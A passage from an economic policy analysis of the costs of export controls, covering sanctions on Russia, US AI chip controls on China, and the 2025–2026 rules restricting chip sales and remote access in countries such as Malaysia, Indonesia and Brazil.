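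The data on chips are the least reliable. The Commerce Department estimated that Russia's access to semiconductors had fallen by nearly 70%, but Reuters found that their declared import value had "risen sharply", according to The Moscow Times (2024). Both could be true only if the average price had more than tripled. Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD imports in Russia fell by up to 95%* reported that official imports of the two companies' processors fell from 537,000 in 2023 to about 37,000 in 2024. Yet Rikor, a Russian computer maker, said it alone had bought more than 120,000 processors in 2024, about 30% more than the year before, with little change in price. Sellers often declare processors under broader product categories or send them through other countries, according to Notebookcheck. Relying on the customs figures would therefore overstate how well the ban on processors had worked.

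### What Russia pays

The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, BOFIT, found that prices of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024 and by 9% for buyers elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Turkish exporters charged Russians 25% to 55% more for sanctioned goods, relative to their other exports. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* notes that Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13% fewer. The price per bearing therefore roughly doubled.

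Other estimates range from almost nothing to a fourfold price, mostly because they compare different things:

| Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Egorov and colleagues | Value per kilogram of sanctioned and other products | No extra rise |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | The same product from the same country, before and after the invasion | 13% rise overall, 122% for strategic goods |
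| Chupilkin and colleagues | Western brands and neutral brands of the same product | Extra rise of about 25% for Western brands |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia and China's other customers pay China for war-critical goods, 2025 | Russia pays about 300% more |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia pays all suppliers and the world price for the same goods | Russia paid less than 50% more for most of the war |

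The 300% figure is a gap between two prices, and Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions of the products. Egorov's result may miss a loss of quality, because Emlinger and Lefebvre found that before the war, imports from the sanctioning countries cost on average 78% more than the same products from elsewhere. Risinger and Hilgenstock report that the premium over world prices seems to have shrunk in recent months, without saying why.

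### Arms makers, other firms and car buyers

The Russian state shielded its supply of a few weapons components but not its arms makers in general. Egorov and colleagues found the largest losses in science and technology, where revenue fell by nearly 18% at exposed firms, meaning those that had relied on banned imports. Farms lost too, and exposed firms won government contracts worth 31% less. In 2014–20, by contrast, the state protected the particular companies that sanctions named. *Sanctions and Misallocation* (Nigmatulina, 2023) found that this protection was strong enough for them to gain 38% more capital than other companies, and that the rest of the economy bore the cost.

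Computer-controlled machine tools are the only group of war-critical goods that Russia now imports more of than before the controls, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock. Both arms plants and civilian factories need them, and Russian buyers pay Chinese suppliers about four times what their other customers pay. Arms plants can pass that price on to the defence budget, but civilian factories have to cover it themselves. OSW, a Polish research centre, describes the erosion of Russia's non-military industry as increasingly inescapable, while Chinese exports keep the war industry going.

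The controls therefore only partly achieved their military aim. Russia's weapons cost more to make and its wider industry is weaker, but Ukrainian officials still regularly find Western components in Russian weapons.

The best-known loss for Russian consumers is in cars. In 2022 AvtoVAZ, Russia's largest carmaker, could not get enough foreign components and began selling a Lada without airbags or anti-lock brakes, after the government had relaxed its safety rules. Chinese models soon dominated the market that Western carmakers had left. Russia raised its fees on imported cars in October 2024 and again in January 2025 to protect domestic production, and car imports from China halved, according to BOFIT's *While China’s car exports to Russia collapse, other exports continue to grow* (2025). These fees are part of what Russian car buyers now pay, so a study that attributed all of their costs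 to sanctions would overstate the effect of sanctions.

Some of the loss was in trade that no government had banned. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues found in *Threat of Sanctions* (2025) that imports of a wide range of goods that were never sanctioned also fell, apparently because traders expected more bans. Western firms' decisions to leave had a similar effect. Chupilkin and colleagues found that imports of a brand fell further if its owner had announced a withdrawal, and that its prices and the share of its goods passing through intermediaries rose more.

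The sanctioning countries also bore costs, mostly through energy prices. *Do Sanctions Backfire?* (2026) reviews studies that generally predict manageable average losses of output but much larger ones for exposed countries and industries, and it cautions that steady output does not mean the costs were small. Households can face much higher prices while factories keep running. Little of this cost came from the export bans. It reflects the combined effects of sanctions, Russia's own cuts in gas supply and uncertainty about the war, so a government planning to control a single class of goods cannot estimate its own likely costs from Europe's gas bills.

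## Who has paid for the chip controls on China

Economists have measured fairly well what US export controls on Chinese companies have cost American suppliers. The evidence on Chinese companies and laboratories is patchy, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on ordinary Chinese people.

### American suppliers and their shareholders

The best estimate comes from a study by Crosignani and colleagues, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It covers American companies whose Chinese customers were added to a US export control list, such as the Entity List, between 2010 and 2022. The researchers matched the lists to a database of suppliers and customers and found 156 affected suppliers with traded shares. They calculated how much further each supplier's shares fell after the announcement than market movements would predict. After 20 days the gap averaged 2.5%, or $857 million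 per company. Multiplying that by 156 gives the $130 billion total mentioned earlier.

The estimates for sales and jobs compare each supplier with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. They cover the period from three years before the listing to three years after. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% relative to the others, and their workforce by 6.6%. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its average. Capital spending did not change significantly, so the suppliers seem to have adjusted more through employment than through investment. Banks also cut their term loans to these suppliers and charged them higher interest.

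Overcompliance accounted for some of the lost trade. Affected suppliers ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and started 60% to 68% fewer new ones.

Savers have also paid for the controls. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that American mutual funds holding the affected shares had lower and more volatile returns.

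These results concern the blacklisting of particular customers, nearly all of it before the AI chip thresholds existed, so they are only a rough guide to the thresholds' costs. The estimates for sales and jobs may also be a little high, because they leave out 17 cases in which a later listing of a customer hurt the supplier's share price more than the first did. Including those cases gave similar but noisier results.

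Nvidia has lost billions of dollars to the controls, but this is small relative to its sales. In April 2025 the Trump administration extended the controls to the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. Nvidia estimated its loss at $5.5 billion, according to *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a commentary from ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes broad chip controls. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, expected to lose up to $800 million. By autumn Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips to China were "essentially nil", Fortune (2025) reported.

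Yet Nvidia's revenue doubled from $57.0 billion in the quarter to October 2025 to $115.8 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to NVIDIA. At the later quarter's rate of profit, $5.5 billion is about eight days' earnings. ITIF argues that American chip companies need global sales to pay for their next generation of products, but Nvidia's accounts do not yet support this. The company probably avoided what happened to the suppliers in the Federal Reserve study because AI companies elsewhere wanted all the chips it could make. If so, a chip refused to a Chinese buyer went to somebody else. The lost market would matter more if the AI boom ended, and it may already matter more to smaller suppliers.

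### The January 2026 rule

In January 2026 Washington reopened part of the market. The new rule lets officials decide case by case on exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which are a generation or so behind the best. Four conditions apply:

- Exports of a chip to China may not exceed a cap that depends on its sales in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must have compliance procedures, which include screening its own customers.
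- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chip's performance and security.
- Chips made abroad incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China.

Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's statement of the second and third conditions, and the others appear in Völkerrechtsblog. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each chip has to travel to the United States and back across the Pacific. Officials can learn from the tests what a chip can do, but once it is in a Chinese data centre, they depend largely on the buyer's screening to learn who uses it.

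Chinese companies were eager to buy Nvidia and AMD chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed requests to sell 3.4 million of them to China. Officials approved 879,868, about a quarter, within six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

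Few of the chips the US approved reached China, because Beijing held them back. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. China first approved imports in August, for Tencent and for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's US allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China.

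Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its revenue, and then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, adds that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. If an H200 costs about $25,000, that stock would be worth $15 billion, more than six times Nvidia's licensed sales to China that quarter. Either most of it was still unsold or the figure of 600,000 is too high.

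For the companies that held American licences, Chinese policy was the main limit on new chips in 2026. Beijing wants to depend less on American technology, and the controls gave it a strong reason to. But attributing the whole shortage of 2026 to American refusals would include chips that Washington had already agreed to sell.

### Chinese companies, universities and start-ups

The controls did make computing scarcer before then. DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose cheap R1 model startled investors in January 2025, called limited access to graphics processing units a significant obstacle, according to *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis of American AI policy by the research firm Rhodium Group. It still obtained enough Nvidia chips to train R1, though outside estimates of the number varied widely. The 2026 applications for 3.4 million chips also suggest unmet demand, but buyers who expect refusals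 have reason to ask for more than they need.

No systematic survey of Chinese laboratories seems to exist, so nobody can say how many projects went without computing power. Publication counts are a poor substitute, because a researcher who lacks chips may work on something else and publish just as much. A shortage of chips can even lead to good papers. ITIF mentions a Chinese team that won an award at an international conference in 2025 for getting weaker chips to outperform high-end ones.

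Chinese universities have been more exposed to American export controls than the public debate suggests. Crosignani and colleagues counted 732 Chinese organisations that the United States had put on three control lists over the years, and 235 of them were universities and other institutions. Some were only on the Unverified List, the mildest of the three. When a university is listed for one department's military work, other departments can also lose their American suppliers, including suppliers of laboratory equipment.

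When chips were available, the largest companies got them first. Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000, together about a quarter of the total, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The search company Baidu and the car maker BYD were also approved. Beijing made similar choices, and Reuters reported that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Universities and small start-ups can rent computing from these companies, but a cloud company that is short of chips will probably serve its own products and biggest customers first.

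All four of those buyers are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although officials approved some licences before the company concerned was listed. The licensing therefore favoured companies that Washington says it worries about over laboratories it worries about less. A practical reason is that a university group that wants 50 chips cannot afford the lawyers and customer-screening staff that a company ordering 100,000 can.

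Chinese companies that lost American suppliers soon found others. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed companies added Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Chinese companies also bought more from foreign companies outside the American rules. The Dutch company ASML, for example, sold chipmaking machines to Chinese customers for years before its government restricted exports. The supplier counts do not measure the quality of what the new suppliers sell.

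### Chinese consumers and patients

No study appears to have measured how the chip controls have affected Chinese consumers or patients. For instance, nobody has published a comparison of how quickly Chinese hospitals adopted AI tools before and after 2022 that isolates the effect of the controls. The available proxies are weak.

The price of AI services suggests little harm so far. Rhodium Group found that in early 2025 DeepSeek charged about 4% of what OpenAI charged for a comparable model. The low price benefited users in China and abroad. But a company can sell below cost to win customers, and prices don't show how often users had to wait or which products were never built.

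The controls may also affect phone buyers. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes Huawei's AI accelerators and smartphone processors on the same advanced production lines, and Rhodium Group asked in 2025 whether it would have room for both. If accelerators get priority, people who want a new phone would have to wait longer or settle for an older processor. This would be another case of the displacement effect, with factory time as the scarce good. Researchers could test for it using data on phone launches, prices and waiting times.

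Gamers lost access to the RTX 4090, the clearest direct loss to consumers, but the card is an expensive luxury and has slightly slower substitutes.

### China's retaliation

China has responded to American controls by restricting exports of metals whose world supply it dominates. In August 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, which are used in phone chargers, LEDs, fibre-optic cable and night-vision equipment. On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The next day China's commerce ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The timing makes the ban the clearest case of retaliation for chip controls. Prices of the metals outside China rose sharply, but the ban does not seem to have shut down any whole civilian industry. China suspended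 it in November 2025 during a trade truce.

China's controls on rare earths stopped civilian factories through licensing delays alone. In April 2025 China began requiring licenses to export seven of these metals and the magnets made from them, which car makers use in motors, sensors and power steering. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift hatchback in Japan. CLEPA, which represents European makers of car parts, said in June that several production lines had shut down and that China had approved only about a quarter of its members' applications.

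Beijing was responding mainly to the tariffs that President Trump had announced two days earlier, so these stoppages should not count as harm from the chip controls. They are better evidence of what a future chip restriction could provoke. China now has the licensing system, and using it harms car workers and car buyers in countries that may have had no say in American policy.

### Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

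The strongest evidence that the controls constrain Chinese AI is about the quantity of computing capacity China has. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

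This is partly because controls on chipmaking equipment have kept China from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. SMIC has to use older machines and expose each layer several times, which adds steps and ruins more chips. According to a Financial Times report cited by Rhodium Group, only 40% of the chips from SMIC's Ascend line were usable by early 2025, up from 20%.

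The 7% figure does not measure the effect of the controls, however. It compares two sites and leaves out the rest of each country's computing and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. American companies also spend far more on data centres and would probably have built the larger ones anyway. Measuring the effect would require knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls.

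American restrictions seem to have delayed Huawei's AI chips more than they sped them up. In 2019 TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 chip in Taiwan. When the restrictions ended that, Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it was making the 910B. ITIF presents this as proof that controls speed up China's replacement of foreign chips and drive its progress. But by ITIF's own account, the move took two years and the new chip was only slightly better than the old one.

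Huawei's chips have since become good enough to answer users' requests with a finished AI model. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Engineers can spread this work across many weaker chips more easily than they can spread training, so the report does not show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for training the largest models.

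Chinese models are also strong. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led an independent index of open-weight models (those anyone can download), according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best American models, which are not open-weight, were still ahead. Chinese companies could train on chips they had stockpiled, rented or smuggled, so a good Chinese model is weak evidence about whether the controls kept chips out.

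Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips matter less than they did, because developers can get more from each chip with better algorithms and because the benefits of AI depend on how widely people use it as well as on who has the best model. In the most convincing reply, Rhodium Group argues that laboratories outside China can copy an efficient method and run it on more chips, so efficiency does not remove the advantage of having more computing power. Efficiency may still let the country with less computing power reach a dangerous capability, but later.

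The disagreement about substitution depends on what China would have done without the controls. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the AI chip rules, and added funds of 204 billion yuan in 2019 and 344 billion yuan in 2024. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but the controls probably made it spend more and gave Huawei customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia. Relaxing the controls has not reversed this. When Washington offered H200s in 2026, Beijing rejected most of them even though Chinese companies needed more computing. That weakens ITIF's hope that sales would keep Chinese buyers on American chips.

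The controls seem to have cut computing power in China considerably, with a smaller effect on the quality of its best models. They would have done more if officials had moved faster. Western newspapers reported the plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory six months before the restrictions took effect, and Huawei used the time to stockpile the memory, according to Rhodium Group.

### The Chinese military

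No public study has measured any effect of the chip controls on the Chinese military. The closest thing to one is a joint statement that the chairmen of two House committees made in April 2026, after a classified briefing by the CIA, the National Security Agency and two departments (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). The chairmen said that the controls had strengthened America's advantage in the AI race. They did not mention any weapon that China had failed to build or any programme that it had delayed, and outsiders cannot check the briefing.

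Supporters of the controls mostly argue that AI is useful in war. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, its chairman, Brian Mast, said that advanced chips were behind what was happening on the battlefields of Iran, Russia and Ukraine. If he is right, keeping chips from an army would be valuable, as long as the army could not get them some other way.

That is doubtful, because the army would probably need relatively few chips. Suppose it needed 10,000 H200s for analysing satellite images, planning and simulated combat. One internet company obtained that many in a few months, and it is about 1% of what Washington approved. The Chinese government could take them from cloud companies without causing much of a shortage. Denying chips to China is more likely to affect the army indirectly, by holding back the whole country's AI. The controls would then weaken the army only to the extent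 that they also set back civilian AI, which would make it very hard to spare civilians.

### The fight in Congress

Opposition to the H200 sales began before the rule took effect. In December 2025 Mast, a Republican, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, under which the government would treat chip exports much as it treats arms sales. It would have to notify Congress of any sale to an adversary of a chip at least as capable as the H20, and lawmakers would have 30 days to review the sale, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, six days after the rule came out, although the White House opposed it, Roll Call (2026) reported. The bill would also ban exports to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for two years.

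The same committee then approved the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to check that exported chips stay where the licence allows. In April it approved the MATCH Act, which aims to cut China off from the machines and parts it needs to make its own advanced chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

Democrats concentrated on the licence records. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded them under the 2018 export control law, which requires the Commerce Department to give such records to the leaders of the relevant committees, according to Meeks's office. Mast published them on 19 November 2026. His committee also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some of its sales. That month, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed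 to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

By then the sales had already stopped; Nvidia had announced the halt two days before Mast's disclosure. As of early December, the January rule still allowed exports, but Beijing was mostly refusing to accept them. Any of the bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

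## Who pays in countries that are not the target

Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in other countries, or get them through middlemen. The US government has twice tried to stop this by restricting what those countries can buy. The Commerce Department never enforced the first attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The second took effect on 19 November 2026, and the five countries it names are still working out what it will cost them.

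### The AI Diffusion Rule

Before 2025, buyers in most countries could import AI chips without a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a licence worldwide, with several exceptions for low-risk sales, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. It sorted countries into three tiers:

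- Top tier: the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could import as many chips as they liked.
- Middle tier: most of the world, from Switzerland and Poland to India and Kenya. Officials would presume approval until a country's imports reached a fixed limit, according to Mondaq's *BIS issues new rule expanding controls*.
- Bottom tier: China, Russia and the other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. Officials would presume denial.

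The limit for each middle-tier country was 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when officials drafted the rule, rates about 15,800 TPP, so a country could import about 50,000. Nvidia's newer B200 rates about 40,000 TPP, so the limit allowed fewer than 20,000.

Every country in the middle tier had the same limit, whatever its population. Singapore, with about 6 million people, could have imported one H100 for every 120 residents, and India, with 1.4 billion, one for every 28,000.

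Small orders did not count towards the limit. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. That many chips would have cost more than $40 million at roughly $25,000 each, so the allowance would have been enough for nearly any university or hospital.

Data centre companies that wanted more chips could apply for a special authorisation, which required them to maintain verified export controls and follow American rules on outbound investment and technology supply chains. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed says this in effect meant accepting American jurisdiction in exchange for access to the best AI. An estimate of the rule's costs based on chip prices would not have included this loss of independence.

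When the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, it objected to the burden on American companies and to the lower status of middle-tier countries. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had argued that the rule would drive those countries to Chinese suppliers. That risk was probably small in the short run, since Huawei could not make enough AI chips even for China.

The Commerce Department never enforced the Diffusion Rule's limits, so nobody can observe what effects they would have had. The rule had also repeated some older guidance, and Morrison Foerster notes that it was unclear whether that guidance still applied after the department dropped the limits. The department did not formally rescind the rule for another 18 months.

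### The rule of November 2026

In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley. So a company in Shanghai that was barred from importing H100 chips could lawfully train a model on thousands of them in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

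The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this kind of rental everywhere. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Officials decide applications case by case. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face export restrictions.

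Significant computing power means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. With the newer B200s, the limit is 300 chips, which fill about four racks. The limit also applies to data centres that are linked to work as one, so operators cannot avoid it by splitting the chips between buildings.

A hospital or a university group would hardly ever rent that much, but the limit still leaves room for serious AI work. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training the V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which calculates as fast as the H100. With 760 of these chips, that would have taken about five months. The limit therefore slows a Chinese developer that stays below it, and would be a much greater obstacle to training today's largest models.

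Online shops and social media companies can still use chips to recommend products or videos, because the bureau does not regard that use as the same kind of security threat. Southeast Asians who use TikTok should therefore notice little difference.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer's customers are. The bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the commerce secretary can add others. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need the licence if the shipments are reported. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Jakarta by meeting the reporting requirements, while an Indonesian competitor has to wait for a licence that officials may refuse.

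Morrison Foerster reports that the bureau removed several of the Diffusion Rule's licence exceptions at the same time. In the five countries, the main exemption now depends on the buyer's nationality, not the size of its order. A university in Bandung that wants 16 advanced chips needs a supplier with a licence.

Two other provisions add to the costs. Data centres and exporters must check who owns and controls their customers, directly and indirectly. Chip factories must already presume that an advanced design is a restricted AI chip unless there is good reason to think otherwise, and the rule gives designers in countries that need licences fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This could make it harder for a Malaysian start-up to get even an ordinary chip made.

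### The costs in the five countries

The rule is just over two weeks old, so most of the claimed costs are forecasts. Many come from unnamed people in the industry, who have money at stake.

The largest claims come from Malaysia. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reported that data centre investments there rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021 to RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, when they made up 43.9% of all approved investment. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Bankers said about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled, possibly for six months. Shares in YTL Power, whose parent company is an Nvidia partner, had lost an eighth of their value, or RM5.5 billion, in a week.

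But Teoh's article appeared on 13 November, three days before Washington announced the rule. Lenders expected new controls by then, but they were also reacting to a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Investigators in Singapore and the United States were looking into whether some of the chips had gone to China, and YTL's investors worried about how much of its business depended on Megaspeed. The stalled deals and the fall in the shares were therefore partly due to the scandal.

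After the announcement, a property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa (2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*) that projects with mainly Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project thought that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. This is one person's guess, and nobody else seems to have published an estimate.

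The boom may have been slowing anyway. Mustaffa puts total approvals for the first nine months of 2026 at RM123.5 billion. If this covers the same kinds of project as the half-year figure, third-quarter approvals were RM27.7 billion, down from an average of RM47.9 billion a quarter in the first half. An assessor who compared next year's approvals with those of early 2026 would probably blame the rule for some of this slowdown.

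Malaysia would also lose much less than the value of any cancelled investment, because much of the cost of an AI data centre is imported chips. Malaysians would lose construction work, taxes, payments for land and electricity, and fairly few permanent jobs. They might also have to pay for unneeded power lines. According to Mustaffa's source, operators may have booked large amounts of electricity in advance to lock in the price, with half of it meant for Chinese customers. The operators would owe penalties for not using it, but if these did not cover the cost of the lines, other electricity customers might have to pay the rest.

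Data centre companies could replace some of the Chinese customers they lost. A banker told Teoh that the companies said demand still exceeded supply, but they could not offer computing power if the chips could not enter the country. If so, the need for import licences could cost Malaysia more than the limit on Chinese customers.

The Malaysian government has mostly cooperated with US controls on AI chips. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also wanted Washington to explain the licences and the restrictions on serving third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November, the ministry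 arranged for operators to be told not to host or serve them.

The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has set a limit on this cooperation. He told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not stop Chinese or other companies from investing and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said American companies could export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. The bureau's summary of the November rule does not include this condition, so he may have been talking about separate trade negotiations.

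Two Singapore ministries said they were consulting affected companies and exploring how to keep "trusted access" for them (Garekar 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Garekar expects a two-tier market, with strict licensing for local and other non-American operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The government seems most concerned about its reputation. A spokesperson said the country did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

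The claims about costs in Thailand come from a single unnamed industry source in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026). The source expects slower and more expensive purchases, spending on customer checks, and delays to projects that depend on Chinese technology companies. American cloud companies would gain an advantage, and Chinese ones might switch to Chinese chips. Ordinary hosting and business cloud services that do not use advanced AI chips should continue as before.

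Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, has prepared three measures in response to US export controls on AI chips, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). Liputan6's *AS Batasi Ekspor Chip AI, RI Siapkan Jalur Diplomasi* (2026) reported that the government is also studying the effects of the controls and preparing to raise them through diplomacy. Analysts warned that the controls could harm investment and operations, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026).

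The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for never explaining why Brazil is on the list. It suggests that the most likely reason is the large data centre TikTok has planned at the port of Pecém, which is under construction. The bureau does give a reason for listing all five countries, the risk of diversion, but its summary offers no evidence about Brazil.

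A Thai or Brazilian company that only uses AI will probably lose little. It can still rent chips from an American cloud company, perhaps in the same city, though it will have fewer suppliers to choose from and may pay more. Local operators that compete with American companies will lose more, as will governments that wanted computing power under their own control.

### The June 2026 model withdrawal

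Governments want that control partly because a Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for everyone. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

The outage lasted 19 days. Customers could still use other companies' models, so the harm was probably modest for most of them. It would have been greater for any business that had built its products around these two models and could not switch in time.

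Owning chips would not have preserved these customers' access to Anthropic's models, because the company controls access wherever the models run. A country with its own data centres could have run open-weight models instead, but these are usually somewhat less capable. Limits on chips matter more to a country that fears another such order, because they also restrict its ability to run open-weight models.

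### Do chip limits hold back development?

Kumar objects on Völkerrechtsblog that Washington is rationing the infrastructure of development. This objection is strongest if the limits stop poor countries from getting chips they would otherwise buy. Most of these countries had hardly any AI chips before the limits existed.

Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins mapped where the largest cloud companies offer AI chips in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). They divided the world into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training models, a "Compute South" with chips better suited to running them, and a "Compute Desert" with none. Their 2025 update, *AI Compute Sovereignty*, found AI chips in just over 30 countries. The survey covers public clouds, so it misses chips that companies and governments keep for themselves.

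*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) included private machines and found an even greater concentration. The United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset, China had 15%, and all other countries together had about 10%. These shares are rough because the data cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total.

American limits cannot explain most of this gap. Kenya, for example, could import AI chips without a licence before 2025, and the Commerce Department never enforced the Diffusion Rule there.

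A poor country such as Rwanda would run out of money and electricity before it reached its limit of 50,000 H100s. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 50,000 would draw about 70 megawatts. Rwanda had roughly 400 megawatts of generating capacity in 2024. The chips alone would cost about $1.25 billion, nearly a tenth of what Rwanda produces in a year. In 2025 Cassava Technologies, an African data centre company, announced one of the continent's largest AI projects, with about 12,000 Nvidia chips for five countries. Even if all of them had gone to one country, they would have used less than a quarter of its limit.

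A shortage of engineers probably holds back some countries too, but it is harder to measure. Supplying poorer countries with computing power may therefore help them more than raising export limits would.

The Diffusion Rule's limits would have mattered much more in middle-income countries that were building data centres quickly. Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity could run about a million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, 20 times the rule's limit. Much of that capacity serves ordinary websites and cloud services, but using only 5% of it for H100s would have reached the limit. American cloud companies could have built more under a separate authorisation, so the limit would have mainly restricted local operators and other non-American companies.

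India is the most serious case for the development argument, because it is both poor and able to use a great many chips. By 2025 its government had arranged for researchers and start-ups to use about 38,000 AI chips at subsidised prices. That is about three-quarters of the number of H100s that all of India could have imported by the end of 2027 under the country limit, although some of the 38,000 were weaker models. Indian companies would have needed many more chips of their own. A limit based on population would have hurt India far less.

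A limit can harm a country that has not yet reached it. Countries need more computing power as AI spreads, and investors may avoid a country that Washington could add to its list at any time. Licensing also costs small buyers proportionately more, and distributors may stop selling to them.

### The right to development and the case for controls on hubs

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development in 1986 by 146 votes to 1, the United States voting against. Under the declaration, states have a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to development. It is not a treaty, so a country cannot sue the United States for breaking it. Kumar's argument works better as a claim that fairness requires giving a state some way to contest a decision that limits its economy.

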